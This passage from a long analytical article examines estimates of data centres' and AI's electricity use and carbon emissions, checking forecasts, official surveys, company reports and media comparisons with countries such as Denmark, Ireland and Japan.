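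News coverage described the match as closer than the study did and added countries to the comparison. National Geographic's *The Most Powerful Data Centers* (2026) says the sites use as much electricity as Michigan or Tennessee. The page description of Udinmwen (2026), *So much for green AI*, describes them as "burning more power than Michigan", which isn't true of any of the four cases. The headline of CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S* (2026) attributes a match with "some states and countries" to the study itself. In *Newsweek*, Edwards did name Worldometer as the source of the national figures.

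States were a sounder comparison than countries. EIA's state figures measure what customers in each state use, so they are almost directly comparable with the sites' use. A figure of around 100 TWh also doesn't imply a rank. Finland and Venezuela, by contrast, are among many countries between 80 and 94 TWh on Ember's list. The sites use less than every country in that group at a load factor of 0.48 and more than all of them at 0.70. Of *Newsweek*'s four countries, the sites exceed only Denmark and Nigeria in every case.

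The same team's earlier paper, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), estimated that 2,132 American data centres of all sizes used 193 TWh. The team called this comparable to Spain (220 TWh) and Italy (298 TWh) and considerably more than Argentina (134 TWh), Norway or Sweden (about 124 TWh each). The comparison with Italy was loose, since Italy uses half as much again. The estimate assumed a load factor of 0.75. At the 0.58 the team now prefers for hyperscale sites, the same data centres would use 149 TWh, much closer to Argentina than to Spain.

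### The share that belongs to AI

These totals cover all data centre computing, not only AI. Guidi and colleagues state that their data can't be used to separate AI from other computing at the sites they studied, although the title of Dominici's article calls these sites the data centres powering AI. To calculate an AI total from a data centre total, analysts must also estimate AI's share, which they define in at least three ways.

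| Source | What counts as AI | TWh in 2025 | Share of all data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Servers optimised for AI | 93 | 21% of Gartner's total |
| De Vries-Gao, with chips installed steadily over the year | Servers with advanced AI chips | 142 | 29% of the IEA's total |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres | 155 | 32% of the IEA's total |

Estimates that count AI servers include those in ordinary data centres, while estimates that count AI-focused data centres leave them out but include the storage, networking equipment and cooling at AI sites. If Gartner's 93 TWh covers only the servers, a PUE of 1.2 would raise it to 112 TWh, closing about a third of the gap with the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data cautions that the line between AI-focused data centres and the rest isn't always clear. Many ordinary services, such as search and video recommendations, have used AI for years on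 equipment that could be counted either way.

AI's share of data-centre electricity applies only to the total it was calculated from. Multiplying the IEA's 32% by the Energy Institute's 788 TWh gives 252 TWh for AI, which is too high because the Energy Institute's total includes cryptocurrency mining. The share also differs between countries. According to Our World in Data, AI-focused sites use around 2% of American electricity, which is two-fifths of the 5% that goes to data centres. That is about 90 TWh, more than half of the IEA's world total for AI.

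AI's share of data centre electricity is also rising fast. Bahi cites Gartner's forecast that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 31%. That comes to 175 TWh, nearly double the 93 TWh of 2025. In Ember's ranking, AI would move from near Finland in 2025 to above Iraq in 2026.

### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA's central forecast for data centres' electricity use in 2030 has changed little in two years. It was 945 TWh in the 2025 report and 950 TWh in the 2026 update. The World Energy Outlook of November 2026 gives roughly 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, which follows the policies governments have adopted or are preparing, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the same figure and describes it as double the current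 level.

None of these projections requires growth to speed up. The IEA's figures of 415 TWh for 2024 and 485 TWh for 2025 imply growth of 17% in a year, while reaching 950 TWh by 2030 would take 14% a year and reaching 1,000 TWh would take 16%. Our World in Data notes that some analysts consider the IEA one of the more conservative forecasters of AI demand.

Other forecasts are a good deal higher:

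| Forecast | Covers | Year | TWh | Present-day match in Ember's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 report | World | 2030 | 945 | Below Japan (1,030) |
| IEA, November 2026 | World | 2030 | about 1,000 | Just below Japan |
| Gartner, 2026 | World | 2030 | more than 1,200 | Well above Japan |
| Berkeley Lab | United States | 2028 | 325 to 580 | From the United Kingdom (321) to above Germany (520) |
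| S&P Global | United States | 2030 | up to about 940 | Below Japan |

The last row is an upper limit based on McCarthy, who reports that S&P Global thinks demand from American data centres could nearly triple by 2030. If the tripling starts from the Energy Institute's 313 TWh, they would use about as much electricity as the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide. The two forecasts can't both be right, and cryptocurrency mining uses too little electricity to explain the difference. McCarthy adds that some analysts expect a meaningful share of the planned projects to be delayed or cancelled.

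The IEA also publishes alternative scenarios, which differ in how fast use of AI grows and how quickly hardware becomes more efficient. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's 2025 report, puts data centres' electricity use in 2035 at about 700 TWh in the lowest scenario and more than 1,700 TWh in the highest. The low end is less than Brazil uses today, and the high end is what India used in 2021.

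### Pairing 2030 with today

The IEA describes its 2030 forecast for data centres as slightly more electricity than Japan consumes today. That wording is accurate, but others tend to drop the word "today" when they repeat the comparison. A country's consumption will have changed by 2030, usually upwards.

The mismatch is probably small for Japan, because its electricity use has been flat or falling for most of the past fifteen years. The choice of national figure matters more. The November forecast of 1,000 TWh is above Japan's net consumption of around 940 TWh but below the 1,030 TWh in Ember's data.

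Aczel and colleagues rank data centres sixth in the world for electricity use, above Brazil, based on a projected 945 TWh in 2030. Brazil used 760 TWh in 2024. If its use grew by 3.6% a year, the rate the IEA expects for the world, it would reach 940 TWh in 2030, about the same as data centres.

Data centres' share of electricity should also be calculated from total consumption in the same year. Data centres using 950 TWh in 2030 would take 2.8% of the 33,600 TWh that the IEA forecasts the world will consume that year, compared with 3.3% of what it consumed in 2025. Berkeley Lab uses matching years in its forecast that American data centres will consume 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity. This implies a national total of about 4,840 TWh, a fifth more than in 2023. The same forecast would be 8 to 14.5% of the 2023 total.

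A range also needs more care than a single number when it is compared with a country's consumption. In 2024, Guidi and colleagues cited a projection that data centres would use 480 to 680 TWh in 2026 and wrote that this exceeds Canada's consumption. Canada uses well over 500 TWh, so the lower part of the range is below that. Gartner's forecast of 565 TWh for 2026 is near the middle of the range, so the projection has held up reasonably well.

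The IEA expects electricity use to grow fastest at AI-focused data centres, from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030. That is a rise from about as much as Iraq uses today to just under what France uses. Other data centres would grow from 330 to 480 TWh, an increase of 150 TWh, which is nearly as much as all AI-focused sites use now.

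## What meters, surveys and company reports record

Every large data centre has an electricity meter that its utility reads. Analysts still have to model how much electricity all data centres use, because utilities report how much they sell, not what their customers use it for.

### Why official statistics have no line for data centres

EIA's figures for American electricity come from ten surveys of the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell it (EIA, 2025). These companies can answer accurately because they already measure electricity to charge for it. In the yearly survey of utilities, Form EIA-861, they divide their sales among residential, commercial, industrial and transport customers. Most data centres are commercial customers, so the form combines their electricity use with that of shops, offices and hospitals.

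EIA also runs the Commercial Buildings Energy Consumption Survey, which records how much energy each building in a sample uses. The survey works well for common types of building. The 2003 edition, for example, showed that buildings put up since 1990 used as much as twice the electricity, for their size, as those built before 1959, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), which reprints EIA commentary. The survey works badly for data centres because they are rare, so a sample catches few of them, and a single large one can use as much electricity as thousands of ordinary offices. It also counts a server room in an office block as part of the office, and years pass between editions.

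The EIA therefore also models data centres in its projections, using assumptions about how much cooling their servers need. Berkeley Lab's latest estimate is also a model, built on equipment shipments. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. That is more than South Korea uses today, and about two-thirds of what the IEA expects data centres to use worldwide that year. Measurements of present use would show which of the two models has the better starting point. Outsiders can't easily check the IEA's model either. It relies mainly on shipment data that belong to market research firms, as de Vries-Gao (2025) points out in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*.

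### EIA's pilots and the proposed survey

EIA had already tried to survey one kind of data centre in 2024, when it used emergency powers to question cryptocurrency miners. It stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters. Tristan Abbey, who became EIA's administrator in September 2025, decided to proceed in stages.

The first stage was three voluntary pilot studies, which EIA (2026) announced on 25 March 2026. EIA identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It sent web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state, and held interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The studies covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that they also covered electricity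 generated on site, which never passes through a utility's meter. Each site received only some of the questions, to save its operator time.

The pilots can't produce a national total. Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that they were voluntary, covered a fraction of American data centres and required a company to report on only one of its sites. EIA didn't claim otherwise, and said in its letter that the answers won't be official statistics. The pilots are meant to find out which questions operators can answer well. EIA planned to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by the end of September 2026, but Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published pilot results as of late November.

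On 27 November, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872 (the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey). It would go every year to all American data centres whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking just under nine hours to prepare, at a total cost to operators of about $1.16 million. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. EIA told Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey, but the notice doesn't specify whether companies would have to answer, and it doesn't list the questions. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

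Even a complete survey would cover less than the existing estimates do. If each response covers one site, 1,400 responses would equal about two-thirds of the 2,132 American data centres that Guidi and colleagues counted in 2024. Berkeley Lab's 2024 estimate is broader still. According to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a paper arguing for more disclosure, it included the servers of telecoms companies, small businesses and branch offices, many of which would fall below 1 MW. A survey total lower than the lab's estimate therefore wouldn't prove the lab wrong.

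Electricity sellers could provide a second source of data. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which is mainly about permits for energy projects, on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). When the bill passed the Senate, Edwards (2026) reported in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that utilities would have to list their sales to data centres separately. A Taiwanese account, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the EIA must revise Form 861 to include computing sites in its regular statistics.

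With both sets of figures, EIA could compare what utilities sell to data centres with what data centres report using. The difference would come from on-site generation, small sites and errors. Some states already have rough estimates of these sales. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) reports that data centres' share of the state's electricity use rose from 3% to 23% in a decade, and attributes 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales since 2020 to them.

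### Ireland's metered series and the European scheme

Ireland's Central Statistics Office has measured data centres' electricity use for every year since 2015. It starts from the meter readings of all customers in the country. The readings don't identify data centres, so staff look for them by searching customer names for known operators, consulting industry reports and the internet, and checking what the largest customers do.

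| Year | Data centres (TWh) | All other customers (TWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 5% |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 11% |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 24.2 | 21% |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 24.9 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 25.3 | 23% |

Data centres account for about three-quarters of the growth in Irish electricity consumption over the decade. This affects comparisons between AI and Ireland, because the country's total already includes the electricity used by many data centres. De Vries-Gao's figure of 26 TWh for Nvidia and AMD chips is less than Ireland's total but slightly more than all Irish customers other than data centres used in 2025.

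The CSO doesn't survey data centres, so its method has no response rate. Its mistakes come from classification, since staff can miss an operator with an unfamiliar name or classify a small server room in a bank as part of the bank. A meter at the grid connection doesn't measure electricity that a site generates for itself. Meters record only kilowatt-hours, so the CSO can't tell AI from other computing.

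The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, half of EIA's proposed threshold, to report their energy use every year to a European database, which publishes only combined figures. Operators can supply details that a meter can't, such as how much of the electricity reaches the computing equipment. But the scheme depends on every operator filing an accurate report, and analysts still have to estimate the energy use of any site that doesn't report.

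### What the companies report

Large technology companies publish their electricity use in yearly environmental reports. De Vries-Gao checked the reports available in October 2025 for eleven companies that make or buy a lot of AI systems. The table gives the main figures, along with figures BestBrokers compiled from the previous round of reports for Digital Journal's *Google consumes more energy than 129 individual countries*.

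| Company | Year covered | Whole company (TWh) | Data centres only (TWh) | Whole company, previous report (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | 32.1 | 30.8 | 25.3 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 to June 2024 | 29.8 | Not published | 23.6 |
| Meta | 2024 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| Tencent | 2024 | 6.4 | Not published | 5.1 |
| Apple | Year to September 2024 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon | 2024 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

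Google and Microsoft each reported using 27% more electricity than in their previous reports, and Meta 20% more, so the figures go out of date quickly. If Google's use grew at the same rate again, it would have reached about 41 TWh in 2025.

The companies describe AI as a reason for this growth, but none of the eleven discloses how much electricity its AI uses. The combined electricity use of Google, Microsoft and Meta rose by about 16 TWh between the two reports. That would be a fair estimate of the increase in AI's use only if their other services used the same amount in both years, which nobody outside the companies can check.

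The reports also cover only part of the world's data centres. De Vries-Gao found electricity figures for eight of the eleven companies, totalling 97.8 TWh, some of which went to shops, offices and factories. That total is a little under a quarter of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres in 2024. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publish no environmental reports.

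Amazon doesn't publish its total electricity use, which is probably the largest of all. It does report that generating the electricity it bought in 2024 emitted 17.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The American companies that publish both their electricity use and these emissions report 0.32 to 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour. If Amazon's electricity is about as clean, the company used 51 to 56 TWh, far more than Google. This estimate is much less reliable than a published figure, because Amazon may buy its electricity in different places, and the total would include its warehouses as well as its data centres.

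Meta's report is the most useful to outside analysts because it gives electricity use for each data centre, as Apple's does. Researchers who estimate a site's electricity use by multiplying its capacity by an assumed load factor could test that assumption on these sites if they also knew the capacity.

### Google and the 129 countries

Digital Journal's headline is based on another BestBrokers calculation, which found that 129 countries and territories each used less electricity in 2023 than Google, which used 25.3 TWh. This comparison is much more reliable than BestBrokers' comparisons for ChatGPT because it uses largely reported data for both Google and the countries. Google publishes its own consumption, and the national figures are the EIA's net consumption. Both exclude grid losses.

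Small errors also make little difference to the result, because only two of the countries that Digital Journal names, Libya (about 25 TWh) and Slovakia (26 TWh), have electricity use within 5% of Google's.

The claim still needs two corrections. The headline refers to "129 individual countries", but the count includes territories. It is also out of date. Google's 2024 figure of 32.1 TWh would put it above Slovakia, Ecuador, Serbia and Ireland as well, using the national figures in the article. Ireland is the closest of these, and its own statistics allow a better test:

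1. Google used 32.1 TWh in 2024, and Ireland's metered consumption was 31.9 TWh in the same year.
2. Google's data centres alone used 30.8 TWh, slightly less than Ireland.
3. EIA's figure for Ireland in 2023 is 32.3 TWh, slightly more than Google used a year later.

Google used about as much electricity as Ireland in 2024, but whether it used more depends on the source. The two totals overlap slightly because both include Google's data centres near Dublin.

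Google's total covers web search, YouTube, Gmail and the computing that Google sells to other businesses, as well as AI. If AI took up between 21% and 32% of its data centres' electricity, the range of estimates for data centres worldwide, Google's AI would have used 6.5 to 10 TWh in 2024. The lower figure is close to Luxembourg's consumption. Google probably devotes a larger share to AI than the average operator, but it hasn't published the share. The share can't be worked out from Google's measurement of energy per Gemini prompt, because that is only a median.

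Digital Journal also states that Google used 56 times as much electricity as ChatGPT. This ratio compares Google's reported use with a modelled figure for ChatGPT, so its accuracy depends on the model. BestBrokers assumed that ChatGPT handled 156.4 billion queries a year at 2.9 Wh each, or 0.45 TWh in total. Google would have used about 480 times as much as ChatGPT at Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, and less than 9 times as much at the 18.9 Wh that BestBrokers adopted later.

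The same article compares Nvidia, whose own sites use 0.6 TWh, with Bermuda, Greenland and the Seychelles. The chips Nvidia sells run in other companies' data centres, and their electricity use counts towards the totals of Microsoft, Meta and other customers. A company's total covers what it runs itself, so a chipmaker's total has almost nothing to do with how much electricity its products use.

### The case for mandatory disclosure

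In 2024, the energy researchers Eric Masanet, Nuoa Lei and Jonathan Koomey published a commentary in Joule called *To Better Understand AI's Growing Energy Use, Analysts Need a Data Revolution*. According to de Vries-Gao, they set out a model for calculating the electricity and water use of AI data centres from the equipment up, and examined whether operators disclose their electricity use, PUE and water use relative to computing. If operators published these basic quantities in enough detail, analysts could calculate much of the rest, including carbon emissions.

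De Vries-Gao extended their check to emissions, and to four levels of detail: the whole company, all its data centres, each data centre, and AI alone. He found that the reports were inconsistent at the first three levels and had no figures for AI alone. Since companies choose what to publish, he argues that governments should require more disclosure. Emissions depend on where the equipment is as well as how much electricity it uses, because a kilowatt-hour causes different emissions on different grids.

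Hankendi, Coskun and Sovacool (2025) write in *Why transparency matters for sustainable data centers and carbon-neutral artificial intelligence (AI)* that the IEA expects AI to use 800 TWh by 2026, as much as Japan. That is more than four times Gartner's forecast for AI servers in 2026. The 800 TWh appears to be an older IEA projection for all data centres and cryptocurrency mining together. An official total for AI's electricity use would have made the mistake easy to spot.

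Hankendi and colleagues give two main reasons why operators keep their data private. Some fear that detailed information would attract cybercriminals to buildings that many other organisations depend on. Many regard their hardware and energy-saving methods as trade secrets. When researchers asked ten large operators for detailed power data in 2019, two supplied some of it and the rest declined, citing competition.

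These reasons are stronger for some data than for others. A list of the servers in each building could help an attacker or a rival. A yearly electricity total reveals much less, and Meta and Apple already publish one for each data centre. EIA would also avoid most of the problem in its proposed survey by publishing only combined figures, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. A separate figure for AI is more sensitive than a total because a competitor could use it to estimate how many AI chips a company is running.

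Making measurements comparable is harder. Hankendi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of 122 data centres in which inconsistent methods changed the calculated PUE by up to 0.4, which could make an efficient site look ordinary. Separating AI's electricity use from that of other computing is also difficult, since the two can share a building, its cooling and sometimes the same machines. But Google did it for Gemini in its per-prompt study, so at least one large operator can do it for a major service.

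A law that required companies to report AI's electricity use would also have to define AI, either by server or by site. EIA's pilots asked operators to classify their data centres by type and to describe their servers. If the final questionnaire keeps both questions, EIA could calculate AI's total under either definition.

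## From electricity to carbon emissions

An electricity meter records kilowatt-hours and says nothing about how a power station generated them. To compare AI's emissions with a country's, an analyst therefore needs one more number, the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour:

**Emissions = electricity × carbon intensity**

Multiplying electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh) by carbon intensity in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (g/kWh) and dividing by 1,000 gives emissions in millions of tonnes. The 2024 preprint by Guidi and colleagues lists intensities of 58 g/kWh for France, 238 for the United Kingdom, 369 for the United States and 582 for China. Data centres using 100 TWh a year would emit about 6 million tonnes a year on French electricity and 58 million on Chinese electricity.

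### Average and marginal intensity

All the power stations on a grid feed the same wires, so nobody can trace a data centre's electricity back to one plant. Analysts therefore need a rule for dividing the plants' emissions among customers. In their study of the largest American data centres, Guidi and colleagues placed each site in its balancing authority, the area in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal. They assumed that a plant generating 10% of the area's electricity supplies 10% of the site's. They multiplied each plant's share by its emission rate, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes, and added up the results to get the average carbon intensity of the area's electricity.

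The marginal intensity is the emissions per extra kilowatt-hour generated when demand rises. Suppose that half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants, which emit nothing as they run, and half from gas plants that emit 400 g/kWh. The average intensity is 200 g/kWh. If the nuclear plants are already running at full capacity, a new data centre's electricity comes entirely from burning more gas, so the marginal intensity is 400 g/kWh, twice the average.

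Guidi and colleagues point out that someone deciding where to build a data centre needs the marginal figure. Comparisons with a country need the average, because emissions calculated that way for each customer add up to the country's total. Counting every customer in the example at 400 g/kWh would give twice the emissions that the region's plants produce.

Yearly averages also hide changes within the year. A data centre needs more cooling on hot afternoons, when the grid may be cleaner or dirtier than usual, and Guidi and colleagues don't know which effect is larger. The age of the emission rates matters less. Guidi and colleagues applied 2023 rates to sites operating in 2024 and 2025, and using 2022 rates instead raised their result by only 3%.

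### Local grids and purchased clean power

Technology companies buy a lot of wind and solar power under contract, and they report the emissions from their electricity in two ways. Computing's *Built at any cost* explains that location-based emissions use the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company consumes the electricity, while market-based emissions use the carbon intensity of the electricity it has bought under contract.

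Location-based and market-based emissions figures can differ greatly. A data centre that uses 1 TWh a year on a grid with a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh has location-based emissions of 0.4 million tonnes. If its owner contracts for 1 TWh from a wind farm, the market-based figure can be zero, even if the wind farm is in another region or generates most of its power at night.

Guidi and colleagues use location-based emissions and disregard contracts unless someone can independently verify that the clean power was generated when the data centre used it. Location-based emissions are also the right choice for comparisons with countries, because a country's total depends on how much fuel its power stations burn, and a contract that assigns a wind farm's output to one company doesn't change that. Lowering the company's emissions to reflect the contract, but not the country's, would make the two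 figures inconsistent.

The choice of accounting method also limits which company data analysts can use. According to de Vries-Gao, Meta reports both kinds of emissions for each of its data centres, but Apple reports only market-based emissions at that level. Google publishes neither for individual sites. De Vries-Gao therefore estimated the electricity use of each of Google's American sites from the water it consumed, then multiplied by the carbon intensity of the local grid. His total for 2023 was 7.2 million tonnes, close to the 6.9 million that Google reported for North America.

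Emissions depend heavily on location, even within one company. The grid intensities in that calculation range from 0.17 tonnes per megawatt-hour (170 g/kWh) for Google's site in Lenoir, North Carolina, to 0.46 for its site in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The same computing would emit 2.7 times as much carbon dioxide in Council Bluffs as in Lenoir.

### Operation and manufacture

Most published figures for AI's emissions cover only the electricity used to run the equipment. Making the chips, servers and buildings also emits carbon dioxide. De Vries-Gao cites research that puts these embodied emissions at 23% of the total for information and communication technology in general. The share is smaller for data centres because they use so much electricity, and he left embodied emissions out.

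Adding them would raise an estimate of operating emissions by at most about 30%, since 23% of the total is 30% of the remaining 77%. Including them also makes a comparison with a country harder to interpret, because much of the manufacturing takes place in countries that don't run the servers.

### De Vries-Gao's estimate for AI in 2025

De Vries-Gao's paper, which the journal *Patterns* published in December 2025, contains the best-known estimate of AI's carbon emissions. He calculated it in four steps:

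1. The IEA estimates that generating 460 TWh for the world's data centres in 2024 emitted 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dividing one by the other gives 396 g/kWh.
2. His count of AI chips had put the power draw of AI hardware at 9.4 GW at the end of 2024 and a possible 23 GW at the end of 2025. Over a full year, these come to 82 TWh and 201 TWh.
3. Multiplying by 396 g/kWh gives 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes.
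4. New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023, so he described AI's emissions as being in the same range as the city's.

Each end of the range applies the power draw on a single date to all of 2025, so neither is a likely total for the year. If the power draw rose steadily between the two dates, AI used 142 TWh and emitted about 56 million tonnes, 8% more than New York City.

The carbon intensity of 396 g/kWh also needs correcting, because it is per kilowatt-hour generated, while the power figures describe electricity that data centres consume. The IEA puts their consumption in 2024 at 415 TWh. Another 45 TWh was generated for them but presumably went to grid losses and the power stations' own use. Dividing the 182 million tonnes of emissions by 415 TWh gives 439 g/kWh, which raises every result by 11%.

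The IEA's figure covers all data centres, and AI hardware may be distributed differently. De Vries-Gao compared it with the environmental reports of eight technology companies, which together imply 356 g/kWh. The six American companies range from 320 to 350 g/kWh, while Baidu and Tencent, the two Chinese companies, are at 640 and 570. Because the American companies run most of their data centres in the United States and Europe, he concluded that a somewhat higher world average was plausible.

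Regional figures support this. About 45% of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States, where the IEA puts the grid's carbon intensity at 321 g/kWh, and 15% is in Europe, where the IEA's figure is 174 g/kWh. For the world average to be 396 g/kWh, the remaining 40% would need an intensity of about 560 g/kWh, which is close to China's.

The table shows the effect of each intensity on the estimate of 142 TWh.

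| Source of the intensity | g/kWh | AI's emissions in 2025 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| US grid, as if all AI hardware were there | 321 | 46 |
| Reports of eight technology companies | 356 | 50 |
| IEA, per kilowatt-hour generated | 396 | 56 |
| IEA, per kilowatt-hour consumed | 439 | 62 |

New York City's 52.2 million tonnes falls inside this range, so the comparison is reasonable. The amount of electricity is the larger uncertainty. At 439 g/kWh, Gartner's 93 TWh for AI servers gives 41 million tonnes, and the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres gives 68 million.

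Company reports suggest that the true figure may be towards the lower end. De Vries-Gao names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta as the largest buyers of AI systems. Together they reported 45 million tonnes of location-based emissions from the electricity they bought in 2024 (for Microsoft, the year to June 2024). That total covers all their operations, including Amazon's warehouses. If AI emitted 56 million tonnes in 2025, either the four companies' emissions rose very quickly or others, such as Chinese companies and CoreWeave, own a large share of AI hardware. Both are probably true to some extent.

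*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI servers in the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes a year. This fits with the other estimates, since AI-focused sites in the United States use roughly 90 TWh, which at 321 g/kWh comes to 29 million tonnes. Guidi and colleagues cite the same result as 24 to 44 million tonnes "between 2024 and 2030", which a reader could easily mistake for a seven-year total, equal to only 3 to 6 million tonnes a year.

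### The Harvard-led study and its revision

The *Nature Sustainability* study of 403 hyperscale sites estimates that they emit 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and use about 82 TWh of electricity. According to Dominici, its senior author, emissions range from 21 to 31 million tonnes, depending on how hard the sites were running. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives a carbon intensity of about 313 g/kWh.

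The same group had published much higher intensities before:

| Version | Sites | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Implied intensity (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 2,132 of all sizes | 193 | 105.6 | 548 |
| Early 2026 draft | 403 hyperscale | 93.7 | More than 52 | About 560 |
| June 2026 preprint | 403 hyperscale | 81.8 | 44.6 | 545 |
| Journal version, November 2026 | 403 hyperscale | About 82 | 25.7 | 313 |

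The June and November versions cover the same sites and the same electricity use, but the November estimate of emissions is 42% lower. Both also attribute about 54% of the electricity to fossil fuels, with 38% from gas and 15% from coal.

That mix is hard to reconcile with the older figure. If fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity and the average was 545 g/kWh, generating each kilowatt-hour from fossil fuels would have emitted about 1,010 grams. That is typical of a coal plant, but 70% of the fossil electricity came from gas, and gas plants emit less than half as much. At roughly 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 400 for gas, the mix averages about 305 g/kWh, close to the figure in the journal version.

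The error may come from the type of emission rate used. In a data note in their June preprint, Guidi and colleagues label the regional intensities "combustion CI". The EPA's database includes a combustion rate that divides a region's emissions by the output of its fuel-burning plants alone. Applying that rate to all of a region's electricity would treat nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power as though they emitted as much as the fossil plants. Multiplying 545 g/kWh by the fossil share of 54% would roughly correct for this, giving 294 g/kWh, or slightly more if the share includes biomass plants, which also burn fuel. This explanation is inferred from the published numbers, but it accounts for nearly all of the change.

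It also explains why the study's finding about location reversed. The June preprint stated that 90% of the sites' electricity use was in areas with dirtier power than the national average of 370 g/kWh. Dominici now puts the share at about a quarter. Almost half of the sites' electricity use is in PJM, the grid area that includes Virginia. The preprint gave PJM a carbon intensity of about 535 g/kWh. PJM's mix of 45.5% gas and 13.8% coal implies around 320, which is below the national average.

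De Vries-Gao had already doubted the 2024 preprint's 548 g/kWh. An earlier study by Siddik and colleagues implied 437 g/kWh for American data centres in 2018, and he thought it odd that the intensity had risen while the American grid was getting cleaner. With the journal version's figure, the intensity falls as expected.

The 2024 preprint probably has the same error. Its electricity mix, 56% from fossil fuels including 16% from coal, gives about 320 g/kWh by the same rough method, which would cut its total from 106 million tonnes to about 62 million. Guidi and colleagues also found that the carbon intensity of electricity for American data centres was similar to Australia's (549 g/kWh) and Mexico's (507). At 320, the closest match on their list would be Italy (331).

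Comparisons over time also change. Siddik and colleagues estimated that hyperscale sites emitted 10.5 million tonnes in 2018 while using 22.85 TWh. In the June preprint, the estimated increase in emissions since then was 3.5- to 5-fold. The journal figure for emissions is 2.4 times the 2018 estimate, with 3.6 times as much electricity used.

### The comparison with Denmark

Dominici writes that the sites emit "roughly what a mid-sized country such as Denmark emits". News reports made the claim stronger. According to Associated Press' *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026), the 400 largest data centres put more heat-trapping gas in the air in a year than all of Denmark did. LAist's copy of the story, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026), also says "more". The page title of WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026)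 says the emissions exceed Denmark's, but the summary below it says "as much" as Denmark. The page title of Udinmwen's TechRadar article says "more CO2 than Denmark".

Denmark has recently emitted about 25 to 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, not counting the effects of land use. The study's central figure of 25.7 million tonnes is near the low end of that range, and its own range of 21 to 31 million extends past both ends. It is therefore fair to say "about as much as Denmark", but whether "more than Denmark" is true depends on the year chosen for Denmark and the load factor assumed for the sites.

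The claim is wrong because it refers to "heat-trapping gas", while the study counts only carbon dioxide. Heat-trapping gases also include methane and nitrous oxide, which in Denmark come mainly from farming, since the country has many pigs and dairy cows. Adding them brings Denmark's total to roughly 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which is above the top of the study's range. This unit converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Including the other gases changes the total for data centres very little, because power stations emit mostly carbon dioxide.

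Atkin, a climate journalist, gave the study's result as 31 million tonnes a year, the top of its range, and called it a massive undercount. The sample does miss about a third of hyperscale electricity use, and scaling up the central figure to include it gives about 38 million tonnes.

### What national and city inventories cover

A country's emissions figure comes from its national inventory, a yearly account of the greenhouse gases released within its borders by vehicles, heating, factories, farms, waste and power stations. An estimate for AI usually covers only the emissions from generating the electricity it uses, but includes them wherever in the world the power stations are.

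For this reason, the country that matches AI in TWh is usually not the one that matches it in tonnes. Denmark shows the difference clearly:

| | 403 American sites | Denmark | Sites as a multiple of Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 82 | About 40 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 25.7 | Roughly 25 to 30 | 0.9 to 1 |
| All greenhouse gases (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | About 26 | Roughly 40 | 0.65 |

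The sites use twice as much electricity as Denmark but emit no more carbon dioxide than it does. Both comparisons are accurate, so a writer can make the sites' footprint look larger by citing electricity or smaller by citing emissions.

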